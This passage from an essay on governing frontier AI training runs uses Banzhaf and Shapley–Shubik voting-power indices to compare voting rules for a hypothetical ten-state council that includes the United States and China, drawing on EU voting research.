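| Compute weights, simple majority or two thirds | 75%: passes | 92.6%: passes |
| Compute weights, 85% | 75%: fails | 92.6%: passes |
| Half and half, simple majority | 51.1%: passes | 67.9%: passes |
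| Half and half, two thirds | 51.1%: fails | 67.9%: passes |
| Separate majorities | 3 of 8 small states: fails | 3 of 8 small states: fails |

In two of these rows, China would get its training run and the United States would not. An American government that had worked this out would refuse the deal or first look for more small states to support its own request.

In Verfassungsblog's *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* (2016), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argued that the EU should begin proceedings against both Hungary and Poland, and that neither should then be able to vote on the other's case. Readers replied that the treaty excludes only "the Member State in question" from voting, and the wording of Article 354 seems to support them. An AI agreement would have to include the broader exclusion from the start.

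In the ten-state example, Scheppele's remedy would leave eight states voting on both requests. Those eight have equal computing power, so counting states and counting chips would give the same result. Each run would get three votes for and five against, and would fail under every rule.

The United States and China might get around this by taking turns. China could support the American run before submitting a request of its own, and the United States could support the Chinese run once the American request had been decided. To prevent this, the agreement could bar any state that votes on another's request from applying for, say, a year. But the United States and China may not sign an agreement that leaves such decisions to eight states without a frontier developer.

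### Alliances and pressure

*Voting in the European Union*, a mathematical study of the EU's voting weights, stresses that the Banzhaf index measures potential rather than actual power, because it treats all combinations of votes as equally likely. In the American request, China's opposition is already known. Under the 85% rule, each small state has 0.2% of the power on the index, but with China opposed, the United States needs all eight of them, so any one can defeat the request. Under separate majorities, each has 7.5%, but none can affect the outcome because China's opposition has already decided it.

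One way to include alliances is to fix the votes of states whose positions are known. Suppose the United States and its three supporters always vote yes, China always votes no, and the other five small states each decide by coin toss. With equal votes, the request needs at least three of the five and has a 50% chance of passing. Under the 85% rule it needs all five, a chance of 1 in 32. Under separate majorities it cannot pass. Under the mixed system it always passes if a simple majority is enough, and has an 81% chance if two thirds is required.

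The Shapley–Shubik index makes a different assumption about how states vote. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) explains that the Banzhaf index suits voters who decide independently, while the Shapley–Shubik index suits voters with similar views, because some proposals appeal to everyone and others to hardly anyone. The study thinks EU members are closer to the second description. For the ten states, the choice of index matters quite a lot:

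| Rule | Index | United States | China | Each small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute weights, 85% | Banzhaf | 49.4% | 49.0% | 0.2% |
| | Shapley–Shubik | 51.1% | 40.0% | 1.1% |
| Half and half, simple majority | Banzhaf | 79.2% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| | Shapley–Shubik | 62.2% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Separate majorities | Banzhaf | 20.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| | Shapley–Shubik | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4.2% |

The gap can be very large in a bigger body. Petróczy gives the example of one voter with 20% of the votes and 200 small voters who share the rest equally. Under a simple majority, the large voter has 97.7% of the power on the Banzhaf index but only 24.9% on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as a coin toss, so the small voters split almost evenly and the large voter nearly always decides. Real governments often vote in blocs, so nobody should take the 97.7% literally. But Petróczy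 also cites research by Dennis Leech that found the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence in real bodies of this kind.

Evidence on whether the indices work is mixed. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) rejected the assumption of random voting in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, but their data came from electorates, not small councils of governments. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people bargained in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power of the participants' blocks of votes, but their shares of the votes did not. The experimenters designed the study to exclude most political forces other than vote trading, so the result is weak evidence about a council whose members depend on one another for chips or defense.

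Neither index measures that kind of dependence. Under equal votes, each small state has 10% of the power, even if its government would never vote against the United States on an important question. The American request got four votes and failed. If pressure had changed the votes of three of the five small states that opposed it, the request would have had seven votes and passed.
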